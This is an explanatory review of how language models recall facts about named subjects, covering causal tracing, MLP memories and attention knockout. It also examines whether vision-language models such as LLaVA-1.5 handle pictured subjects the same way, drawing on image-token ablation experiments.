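# Does factual recall in language models work the same way when the subject is an image?

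## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how its internals are tested

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and produces text. Most of these models consist of an image encoder joined to a large language model, called the backbone, which generates the answer. A user can ask where the Space Needle is by typing "Where is the Space Needle?" or by uploading a photograph of the tower and typing "Where is this building?" In both cases the model has to supply the link between the tower and Seattle from its own weights, because neither the typed question nor, normally, the photograph contains the city's name.

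Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how text-only models recall facts about a subject named in a typed question. Early and middle layers add facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and attention later carries the relevant fact to the position where the model produces its answer. A vision-language model could do the same when the subject is a region of a photograph, since its backbone is still a language model. But the photograph has no name in it, so there is no last token of a name where the model could add those facts.

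### What one layer does

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention computes its contribution from the vectors at other positions, weighting some more heavily than others, using several parallel units called heads. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) uses only the vector at a single position, which it multiplies by a matrix, passes through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva,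 Bastings and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this difference. If the answer depends on the word "Needle", attention must have moved information from that word towards the end of the prompt, because the MLP cannot move information between positions.

A causal mask also limits each position to attending to itself and earlier positions. The model therefore processes "Space" without information from "Needle", which comes later, and the whole name is first available at its last token. The last token of the prompt can attend to the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model multiplies that token's vector by an output matrix to give every item in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

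### From photograph to image tokens

Much of the research on this question uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is small and old by current standards. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) chose the LLaVA design for their interventions in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* because it is simple.

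The model first converts the photograph of the Space Needle to a square of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all. An image encoder called CLIP turns each patch into a vector. CLIP's developers trained it alongside a text encoder so that an image and its matching caption would get similar vectors. A small two-layer network called the projector then maps each patch vector into the backbone's input space. In the 13-billion-parameter version, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), this increases each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120. The model places the resulting 576 image tokens before the tokens of the question. The backbone processes the image tokens the same way it processes words, with the same layers and the same mask.

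The mask has a consequence that is easy to miss. Because the image tokens come before the question, they can't draw on it. Whatever the backbone computes at those 576 positions is identical for "Where is this building?" and "What colour is the sky?", so if it loads facts about the tower there, it has to load them without knowing which one the user wants. (Text can work like this too. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the name also comes before the part that says which fact to retrieve.)

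Training happens in two stages. In the first, the projector learns from captioned images while the encoder and the language model stay frozen (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Liu and colleagues used 558,000 image-caption pairs for this stage. The second stage uses 665,000 examples of instructions and answers, and also changes the language model's weights. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5 is therefore not quite the same as the original text-only model, which complicates any comparison between them.

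A pictured subject is usually spread over more tokens than a name. "Space Needle" takes up a few tokens, but in a photograph the tower might fill a strip three patches wide and twenty tall, or sixty object tokens, and it is not clear which of them corresponds to "Needle". The bottom-right patch comes last of the sixty, so its token can draw on all the others, but the patch itself may show only a bit of concrete.

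Image tokens also have no entry in the vocabulary. The projector produces them, and they need not resemble any vector in the table of word vectors that the backbone used throughout its training. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) describes image tokens as soft prompts, meaning input vectors that steer a language model but do not decode to meaningful words. The backbone's MLPs learned to respond to text, so experiments are needed to determine whether they respond usefully to image tokens.

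Finally, an image token has already been through CLIP when it enters the backbone, and in CLIP every patch can attend to every other patch without a mask. The vector for "Needle", by contrast, contains no information about its neighbours when it enters the first layer. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the backbone. Some of the work of recognising the tower may be done before the backbone starts, and the vector for a patch of empty sky may already contain information about the tower beside it. Layer 5 of the backbone is therefore an early stage of processing for a word, but for an image it comes after all the processing in CLIP.

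Not every vision-language model follows this plan. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, sort models into three designs:

- Adapter models, such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, connect a pretrained language model to an image encoder through a small trained network.
- Natively multimodal models, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, learn from images and text together from the beginning of training.
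- Cross-attention models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, give the backbone extra attention blocks that read the encoder's output directly.

With cross-attention, the image need not occupy any positions in the backbone's token sequence, so the question of what happens at the subject's tokens is not well defined. Models with the same architecture label can also differ greatly in training. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 both count as adapter models, but Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training used more than 4 trillion tokens, while LLaVA-1.5's used about 1.2 million examples.

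### Naming a thing and knowing a fact about it

Discussions of this subject often mix up three tasks, which the same photograph can illustrate. To answer "Is there a tower in this image?", a model has to recognize a category, which it can do without ever having come across the Space Needle. To answer "What is the name of this building?", it has to identify an individual, telling this tower apart from every other observation tower. Only "Where is this building?" requires a stored fact about that individual beyond its name.

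The text-only account describes how models recall facts, while some of the best-known work on images is about how they identify categories. Neo and colleagues, for example, study object identification and say that they do not study factual association. An experiment in which the model answers "tower" can show how information gets from the image tokens to the answer, but not much about whether MLPs add further facts to those tokens, since the answer doesn't need any.

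Cohen and colleagues treat naming the spouse of the actor Robin Williams from a photograph as two steps, identifying him and then extracting the fact. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, make the same distinction for recent models that reason at length before answering. They call naming the entity a one-hop task and answering a question about it a two-hop task. The two-hop account, which holds that these hops must happen in sequence inside the network, is a hypothesis about mechanism, and a person's ability to split the question in two doesn't establish it.

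In practice, identifying a subject and recalling facts about it can overlap. Min and colleagues give the example of a painting in which two keys lie beside a seated man. Keys are the traditional attribute of Saint Peter, so a model that uses them to name the man has used a stored fact to identify the subject. A model can also answer a question about a subject without identifying it. Cohen and colleagues point out that a national team jersey reveals an athlete's probable native language, even if the model doesn't know who the athlete is. A Seattle street sign in a photograph of the Space Needle would similarly reveal the tower's location.

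### Tools that change the computation

Much of the text-only account comes from a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) explains it using a prompt about the Space Needle. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the experimenter saves all the internal vectors. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. The final run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter restores a single internal vector to its clean value. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the restoration, the total effect of the damage is 0.8 and the indirect effect of the restored vector is 0.4. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and position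 to map where restoration helps. For a photograph, the experimenter damages the image tokens instead of the name.

A large effect means that restoring the vector was enough to bring back much of the answer, not that the vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this distinction in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (activation patching is the general name for swapping internal vectors between runs). If the answer needs two components, restoring either one alone has no effect, and the map misses both. The reverse experiment, which damages one component in a clean run, catches that case but misses components that can replace each other. Patching also traces only what differs between the two runs. If the corrupted input is a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, any component that only registers "the answer is a city" behaves the same in both runs, so patching doesn't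 detect it.

The results also depend on the type of damage. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping in a different subject. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect at the MLPs was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts a model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend the swap.

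Changing one component at a time can miss some interactions between components. If component A feeds component B, patching A makes B recompute from the new A, and patching B leaves A unchanged. No run combines a changed A with an independently set B, so an interaction that appears only in that combination can go undetected. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove this for an idealised case in which B's recomputed value is a straight-line function of A's, b = ma + c. If a₀ is A's clean value, the product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero in every single-component run, so any amount of it could be present in the true mechanism without affecting the results. They then ran the missing combinations on one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, and the measured effect of the later component changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the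 median run. This is reassuring for that circuit, but it doesn't show how large the interactions are in a vision-language model.

Patching is also slow. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers and about 600 positions for a short question with an image, so testing attention and MLP separately at every position would take roughly 38,000 runs per photograph. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to approximate the results. Suppose patching changes the vector a at some component by δ, and let M be the answer's score as a function of that vector. Patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates this difference as the dot product of δ and the gradient of M at a. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the components.

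Attribution patching makes a linear estimate, but networks are nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the curvature of the network downstream of the component. It suggests comparing the size of that curvature term with the estimate; when the two are about equal, the estimate is unreliable. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so a few well-chosen exact measurements can correct much of it. More worrying for the present question, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that the method can produce significant false negatives, giving low scores to components that matter. A blank region on an attribution map is therefore weaker evidence than a bright one, and it needs to be checked with real patching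 before anyone concludes that the model doesn't use that region.

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced, blocks a route instead of restoring a state. The experimenter sets the attention from one position to another to zero, usually across several neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. For the photograph, the experimenter would stop the last token from attending to the object tokens. If blocking attention in certain layers causes a sharp fall, information the answer needs travels along that route in those layers. Geva and colleagues distinguish this from causal tracing, which looks for where information is located. Knockout doesn't show what the information is, and it tests only the routes the experimenter blocks. If the tower's identity goes first to the word "building" in the question and from there to the last token, blocking the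 direct route may not lower the probability, even though the answer depends entirely on the image.

### Tools that only read

The logit lens passes a vector from an intermediate layer through the model's output layer, as if the computation had ended there, and produces a ranking of words. If "tower" ranks first at an image token in layer 20, the vector there is already close to one the model would use to output "tower". That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any later layer uses this information. Nor does an uninterpretable result show that the information is absent. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a case in the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, but a lens with a small trained correction for each layer gave interpretable results in earlier layers. Those layers held the information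 in a form that the output layer couldn't decode.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as which object an image shows, from the model's internal vectors. It can pick up information in forms that the logit lens misses. However, according to Bau Lab's course notes, the researcher must fix the set of labels in advance, and the probe may find information that the model never uses. Venhoff and colleagues average the vectors over the question tokens, not the image tokens. If a probe fails at an early layer of LLaVA, the model may not have recognised the object yet, or the object's identity may just not have moved from the image tokens to the question tokens yet.

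## How language models recall a fact about a named subject

Most research on factual recall uses short prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". Each prompt gives a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (which city it is in), and the model has to supply the attribute (Seattle). Researchers usually keep only the prompts that the model completes correctly, so the results describe successful recall.

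### The MLP as a key-value memory

An MLP's calculation, with its two matrices and the nonlinear function between them, is also a sum over the MLP's neurons, the individual numbers in its middle step:

MLP(x) = φ(x · k₁) v₁ + φ(x · k₂) v₂ + … + φ(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the input vector and φ is the nonlinear function. The formula omits bias terms. For each neuron, the first matrix holds a key vector kᵢ and the second holds a value vector vᵢ. The more closely x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the MLP adds to the residual stream. The number of neurons, n, is typically four times the length of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, has vectors of 1,600 numbers, so each of its 48 layers holds 6,400 key-value pairs.

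*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the words that tend to follow that pattern. The coefficients φ(x · kᵢ) need not sum to one, so an MLP can add many values at once.

Meng and colleagues use a slightly different picture, in which a fact belongs to a pattern of activity across many neurons. They treat the second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a pattern k into an output Wk. Suppose W stores two facts, with outputs v₁ and v₂, whose patterns k₁ and k₂ have length one and are at right angles. Setting W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ gives Wk₁ = v₁, so the first pattern retrieves exactly the first fact. If the patterns overlap slightly, with k₁ · k₂ = 0.1, then Wk₁ = v₁ + 0.1v₂, which contains a little of the wrong fact. With many thousands of facts in one matrix, some overlap is unavoidable.

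In both accounts, an MLP returns what it stored about the Space Needle only if its input resembles the input that the name produces. To retrieve the same facts, a photograph of the tower would have to produce a similar enough vector at some position in the backbone.

### Where restoring one vector brings back the answer

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts the model knew. On average, it gave the right answer a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% after they added noise to the subject's name. The total effect of the noise was about 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one vector at a time and measured its indirect effect.

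Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the total effect. This effect at the name was the new finding. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, but that was expected, because restoring the final vector at the prompt's last token always restores the answer.

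They also restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. Restoring one layer's output usually made almost no difference, which suggests that the model accumulates the information over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in the layers around layer 32 brought the probability back up to 16.5%.

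These windows limit how precisely the results can locate an effect. The MLP peak at layer 17, for example, comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together. Zhang and Nanda found that noise also tends to inflate such peaks.

Meng and colleagues tested whether recall depends on the MLPs at the name. They restored a vector there while holding the MLP outputs at the same position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between low and high layers. The likely explanation is that a vector in a low layer identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer, which the MLPs above it have to add.

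Meng and colleagues therefore propose that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that encodes the subject and output its stored properties. These properties accumulate at the last token of the name until attention in higher layers copies them to the last token of the prompt. The maps for two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, look similar, although attention in the first layers seems to play a bigger part in those models.

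Sometimes an earlier token in the name matters more than the last one. For "Windows Media Player", the model looks up the manufacturer at "Windows". For Madame de Montesson, the title "Madame" seems to determine most of the model's answer about where she died. In both cases the first word already narrows down the answer. So the lookup may happen wherever the model first has enough information, which is often the end of the name. This is relevant to photographs, where a subject has no final word but may have one very recognisable part.

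### From the subject to the answer in three steps

The vector at the last token of "Space Needle" may contain many facts about the tower, and the model still has to select the one that completes the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J make this selection, using about 1,200 prompts for each model. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

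The causal mask prevents GPT-2 from using "is owned by" when it processes "Music", so the MLPs at that position add a range of associations rather than the owner specifically. In layer 20, for instance, one neuron adds a value vector whose top words under the logit lens include "Technology", "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud". Information about the relation moves to the last token, "by". A gradient-based analysis suggests that this transfer finishes within the first few layers, after which the vector at "owned" no longer affects the answer. In the upper layers, attention from "by" to "Music" extracts "Apple".

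Another Apple product, the iPod Classic, shows how the subject's vector changes across layers. At the last token of the name, the top words in layer 25 are generic product words such as "Edition", "Series" and "Mini". By layer 35, they include "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple".

Geva and colleagues call the first step enrichment. To measure it, they counted how many of the 50 top-ranked words at the last token of each name also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, leaving out common words. This share reached almost 50% in the upper layers of both models. In GPT-2, the share was only 4.1% for the average of the name's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. Setting the early MLP outputs at the name's last token to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

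This is good evidence that the MLPs supply the associations. But the measure counts related words, not all of which are true of the subject. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Attention knockout experiments provide evidence that information about the relation moves to the last token. Blocking the last token from attending to the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking it from attending to the name lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the effect peaking in later layers. The subject's information moved at the same stage whether its name came first in the prompt or later. Part of the 60% drop is probably a side effect of the method, because GPT-style models do worse when they can't attend to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When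 Geva and colleagues left that token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40%.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the relation appearing at the last token in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. Given "The official religion in Thailand is", the model should produce "Buddhism", but the logit lens can first show "religion" as the top word at the last token. At layer 16, a word for the relation ranked first in 43% of the English prompts.

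For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top word in an attention or MLP output at the last token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, the top word matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts with attention outputs and 31.3% with MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention match rate to 30.2%.

Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the last token of the name, so attention does more than copy the top-ranked word from the subject. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

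### What "refine-then-extract" means

Neo and colleagues introduced the name "refine-then-extract" to summarise Geva and colleagues' account before testing vision-language models. In their summary, MLPs refine information at the subject tokens, and attention then transfers it to the last token. They mention that other researchers found a similar sequence in arithmetic tasks, so language models might work this way in general.

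The label is useful, but it leaves out the movement of the relation. "Refine" could also suggest that the MLPs only sharpen existing information, whereas Geva and colleagues' "enrichment" means adding information that the input didn't contain. With a photograph, sharpening can happen without enrichment, since the vectors at the object tokens could become steadily more like the word "tower" without gaining any information about Seattle.

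People, including Geva and colleagues, also use "extract" loosely. In their conclusion, they describe facts as "extracted eminently by the MLP sublayers" and then use the same verb for attention. The MLPs get facts out of their weights and add them to the subject's vector. Attention then gets one fact out of that vector and moves it to the last token. It is clearer to say that the MLPs at the subject supply the facts, and to keep "extract" for selecting the answer, which is done mostly by attention.

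However, the roles of MLPs and attention overlap. MLPs sometimes extract the answer, as the 31.3% figure shows, and attention weights store some facts. In 30.2% of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already linked a word in the subject's name to that answer. One head in layer 37, for example, links "iPod" to "Apple". An experiment that finds no MLP lookup at the subject therefore doesn't rule out stored knowledge.

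### Several routes to the same answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that the model Pythia-2.8B adds up contributions from several paths from subject to answer, although the three steps suggest a single one. They measured how much each attention head and MLP directly raised or lowered the scores of possible next words, and split each head's contribution among the words it attended to.

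Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend mainly to the subject and raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, without favouring Italy. Some heads do both, and MLPs at the last token also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because it is both a country and associated with the Colosseum. Most of these components couldn't produce the right answer alone.

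Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could start a score at −1.5, then add 1 if the number is divisible by 2 and another 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 9 and −1.5 for 7, so only multiples of 6 get a positive score.

Some subject heads raise the scores of the same attributes whatever the prompt asks for. With "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that specialises in sports still raises the score of "basketball". The model can still answer correctly because the relation adds little to that score. This somewhat changes the third step, which Geva and colleagues describe as the last token using the relation to query the subject for a particular attribute.

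The analysis used a small, handwritten set of prompts and measured only direct effects on the output. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Even so, the additive account matters for interpreting experiments with images. When someone asks a vision-language model which city a building is in, the question alone can raise the scores of many cities, so a wrong city name is not evidence that the model recalled anything about the building.

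### Other models and other kinds of knowledge

The early work used GPT-style models, and later studies repeated it on different kinds of model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, they mostly found the same MLP site as the early work, at the subject's last token. In the Qwen family, early attention layers at that token also had large effects, and they conclude that attention contributes more than the MLPs there.

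Choe and colleagues' results support a weaker conclusion, that MLP and attention layers are probably both involved. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they replaced the outputs of the most influential layers with corrupted ones. Doing this to MLP layers removed 83.55% of the restoration effect, while doing it to attention layers removed only 8.25%. They attribute the small figure for attention to information taking other routes, and removing attention outputs completely did cause a substantial drop on a different measure. Qwen models are the backbone of several vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL, so studying only the MLPs in those models could miss part of the process.

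Another test concerns the causal mask, which seems to explain why enrichment happens at the last token of a name. Masked diffusion language models have no such mask. They fill in hidden words over several rounds, and every position can attend to the entire text, so even "Space" can draw on "Needle". Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two of these models with ordinary ones of similar size. Noise damages some models more than others, so they expressed each indirect effect as a share of the damage:

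normalised IE = 100 × (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

All four models had the same two sites, an early one at the last token of the subject, where MLPs did most of the work, and a late one at the answer position, where attention did. The diffusion models' peaks were weaker and more spread out, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. One of them, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the pattern. But the other, LLaDA, learned from scratch, so the causal mask can't be the only reason for the last token's special role. Park and Jo also saw a smaller contribution from early attention in Qwen2.5 and Dream, which fits the view that Qwen models use both. (They caution that the place where tracing locates a fact need not be the best place to edit it.)

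Results from multilingual models complicate the last step. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) finds the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even with English prompts. Late MLPs also matter more than in GPT-2. In EuroLLM and XGLM, they often make the answer the top prediction before any attention layer does, although attention still dominates in English.

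One reason may be that some of the late MLP "extraction" is translation. Lu and colleagues found that when Llama-3.2-3B answers a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer typically ranks first at around layer 21, and MLPs in layers 22 to 27 then convert it into Japanese. Fierro and colleagues count an extraction only when the top word matches the final output, so if attention extracted "Buddhism" and an MLP translated it, they would attribute the extraction to the MLP. However, the two groups studied different models.

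Fierro and colleagues also took the last-token vector from an English prompt and inserted it into a prompt that was in another language and named a different subject. The model could apply the relation from the English prompt to the new subject, so its representation of a subject seems to be largely independent of the language. This shows that the same recall process can work on more than one form of input, although a photograph differs from an English name much more than a Japanese name does.

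The layers involved also depend on the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical example. In GPT-J, the formulas and descriptions had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, and the numerical examples in layers 13 to 15. All of these peaks were at the last token of the subject. The account therefore gives a fairly reliable token position for a named subject, but no set of layers that holds for every model and question.

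### What the account predicts for a photograph

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Space Needle and asks, "Where is this building?" If the backbone treats the tower's image tokens as it treats the tower's name, experiments should show the following:

- Damaging the object tokens should hurt the answer far more than damaging the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image. One or a few of them may play the part of the name's last token.
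- Facts about the tower, such as its connection with Seattle, should build up at the object tokens in the early and middle layers. They should appear there whatever the user asks, since the image comes before the question.
- MLPs at the object tokens should supply those facts, so cancelling their outputs should reduce recall more than cancelling attention there. (In a Qwen backbone, early attention may matter too.)
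- The name and the photograph should draw on the same MLP weights. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should then change the answer to both versions of the question.
- Attention should carry the answer directly from the object tokens to the last token in the middle and upper layers, after information about the question has arrived there.
- The backbone has to recognise the tower early enough for the MLPs that store facts about it to respond. If recognition comes too late, the model may be able to name the tower and still fail to say where it is.

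## Where information about an object sits among the image tokens

To damage the subject of a typed prompt, an experimenter adds noise to its name. Adding noise to the object tokens of a photograph may not have the same effect, because patches exchange information inside CLIP and the information that identifies the tower could have ended up in other tokens.

Neo and colleagues tested two hypotheses about where information about an object sits. The first is that it stays at the object's own patches. Joseph and Nanda had seen something like this in an image classifier, where the tokens at an object's location came to resemble the label for that object. The second is that the encoder gathers information about the whole image in a few background tokens, called register tokens, and that the backbone mainly relies on those.

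### The register-token hypothesis

The second hypothesis comes from *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, in which Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large image encoders produce a few tokens with abnormally large norms (vector lengths). In DINOv2, the encoder they studied most closely, about 2% of tokens had norms roughly ten times the usual size. These tokens were at patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as plain background.

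Probes showed that a high-norm token contained little information about its own patch. They recovered its position in the image 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for an ordinary token. But a single high-norm token was far better than an ordinary one for classifying the whole image, with 79.1% accuracy against 17.1% on aircraft models and 84.9% against 18.6% on bird species. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder discards what a redundant patch shows and reuses its token to store information about the whole image. When they trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, the high-norm background tokens disappeared.

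Recognizing a landmark is similar to telling one aircraft model from another. If LLaVA's encoder works this way, the token that best identifies the Space Needle might be one for a patch of empty sky.

### Replacing tokens before the backbone reads them

Neo and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. They chose simple images with fewer than four labelled objects, in which the target object was the only one of its kind and covered about 2–4% of the picture. Because models sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, the team also made a copy of each image with the object hidden under noise. They kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the copy, which left 4,318 images.

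They then replaced some of the image tokens after the projector and before the first layer of the backbone. Each chosen token became the same vector, the average of all image tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. This removes what was specific to the patch while keeping the input fairly close to what the backbone normally receives. They measured how many correct answers became wrong, using three kinds of question:

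- **Description:** They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether it still mentioned the object.
- **Yes/no:** They asked whether the object was in the image.
- **Open question:** For 100 hand-picked images, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" and compared the model's next word after "It is a".

They chose the tokens in five ways: the object tokens, the object tokens plus their neighbours, the register tokens (those with a norm more than two standard deviations from the mean), random tokens, and tokens with high integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that moves the input from a baseline to its real value in small steps, here 50, and averages the gradient of the answer's score along the way. It should pick out the tokens that matter most for answering "Yes", wherever they are. LLaVA-1.5 lost the following shares of its correct answers:

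| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The location of the replaced tokens clearly matters. The object's tokens and those next to them make up less than 6% of the 576 image tokens, yet replacing them did more damage than replacing 40 tokens chosen by gradients. Even replacing 250 random tokens caused drops of only 24%, 0% and 17%.

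The low figures for register tokens are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only about three per image, and replacing five tokens chosen by gradients did about as little damage. The third row is better evidence against the register hypothesis. Replacing the object and two rings of neighbours left most of the background untouched, including most of the register tokens, but LLaVA-1.5 still lost 64–92% of its answers, so the information in the remaining register tokens was rarely enough to identify the object.

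These percentages also seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. For the object, register and gradient tokens, every LLaVA-1.5 figure for description and yes/no questions is a multiple of 1/39, and every figure for open questions is a multiple of 1/90. If the description results do come from 39 images, 72% is 28 images and 49% is 19. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are more reassuring. Its yes/no figures fit a sample of 488 images, and it lost 86% of its answers without the object and adjacent tokens, compared with 27% without 40 tokens chosen by gradients.

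### Why the border tokens matter so much

Adding a single ring of neighbours more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's losses on all three kinds of question. Part of the reason may be the ring's size. An object of about twelve tokens is roughly three patches by four, so the ring around it contains more tokens than the object does. The ring may also contain parts of the object, because objects don't follow the patch grid and the selection could have missed patches with only a sliver of the object.

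The encoder probably also moves information about the object into nearby patches. According to *FlowCut* (2025), a patch in CLIP first receives information mainly from its near neighbours, and later from distant patches through a token that summarises the whole image. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) attributes most of the information about object parts in LLaVA to this exchange between patches in CLIP. That experiment examined what a region receives from its surroundings, but attention in CLIP works in both directions, so the surrounding patches can also receive information about the object.

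But the ring also contains context. If the question is "What is on the bed?", the tokens next to the object show the bed, and replacing them may make the question harder to interpret. Replacing random tokens, as Neo and colleagues did, doesn't control for this because those tokens are scattered over the image. Replacing a compact block of the same size around a different object would be a fairer comparison.

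The choice of images matters too, because it favours the first hypothesis. The noise filter removes any image whose surroundings would let the model identify the object, so the losses apply only to objects that the model has to see. The target objects also cover only 2–4% of the image, so a summary of the whole image is less likely to include them. Both choices make sense for studying object tokens, but they don't match a typical photograph of the Space Needle, where the tower is the main subject and the skyline behind it may be enough to identify it.

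### Naming an object and locating it

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the ablation with both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and with a newer model, InternVL3.5-8B. They compared listing the objects in an image (classification) with giving the coordinates of a box around one of them (localisation). They also painted each object out of its image to filter out guesses. This filter was important because the models output "yes" in response to a yes/no question about the missing object in 56–70% of cases.

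The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 2,248 objects that remained, with classification before the slash and localisation after it:

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 35.3 | 65.3 / 47.0 | 83.3 / 72.6 |
| Object's interior only | 55.3 / 31.7 | 65.5 / 43.7 | 81.9 / 72.4 |
| Object | 19.4 / 5.9 | 31.4 / 7.4 | 33.2 / 11.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 11.3 / 0.7 | 15.1 / 0.6 | 23.7 / 3.8 |
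| Register | 59.5 / 35.1 | 65.0 / 46.5 | 83.4 / 72.6 |

Replacing the object tokens removed two-thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct classifications, whereas Neo and colleagues found that it removed a third of descriptions. The objects here were larger, covering about 8% of the tokens, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues counted any patch that overlapped the object by even one pixel as an object token. The object tokens here may therefore include some of the tokens that mattered in Neo and colleagues' ring around the object. Replacing the register tokens again made almost no difference to either task.

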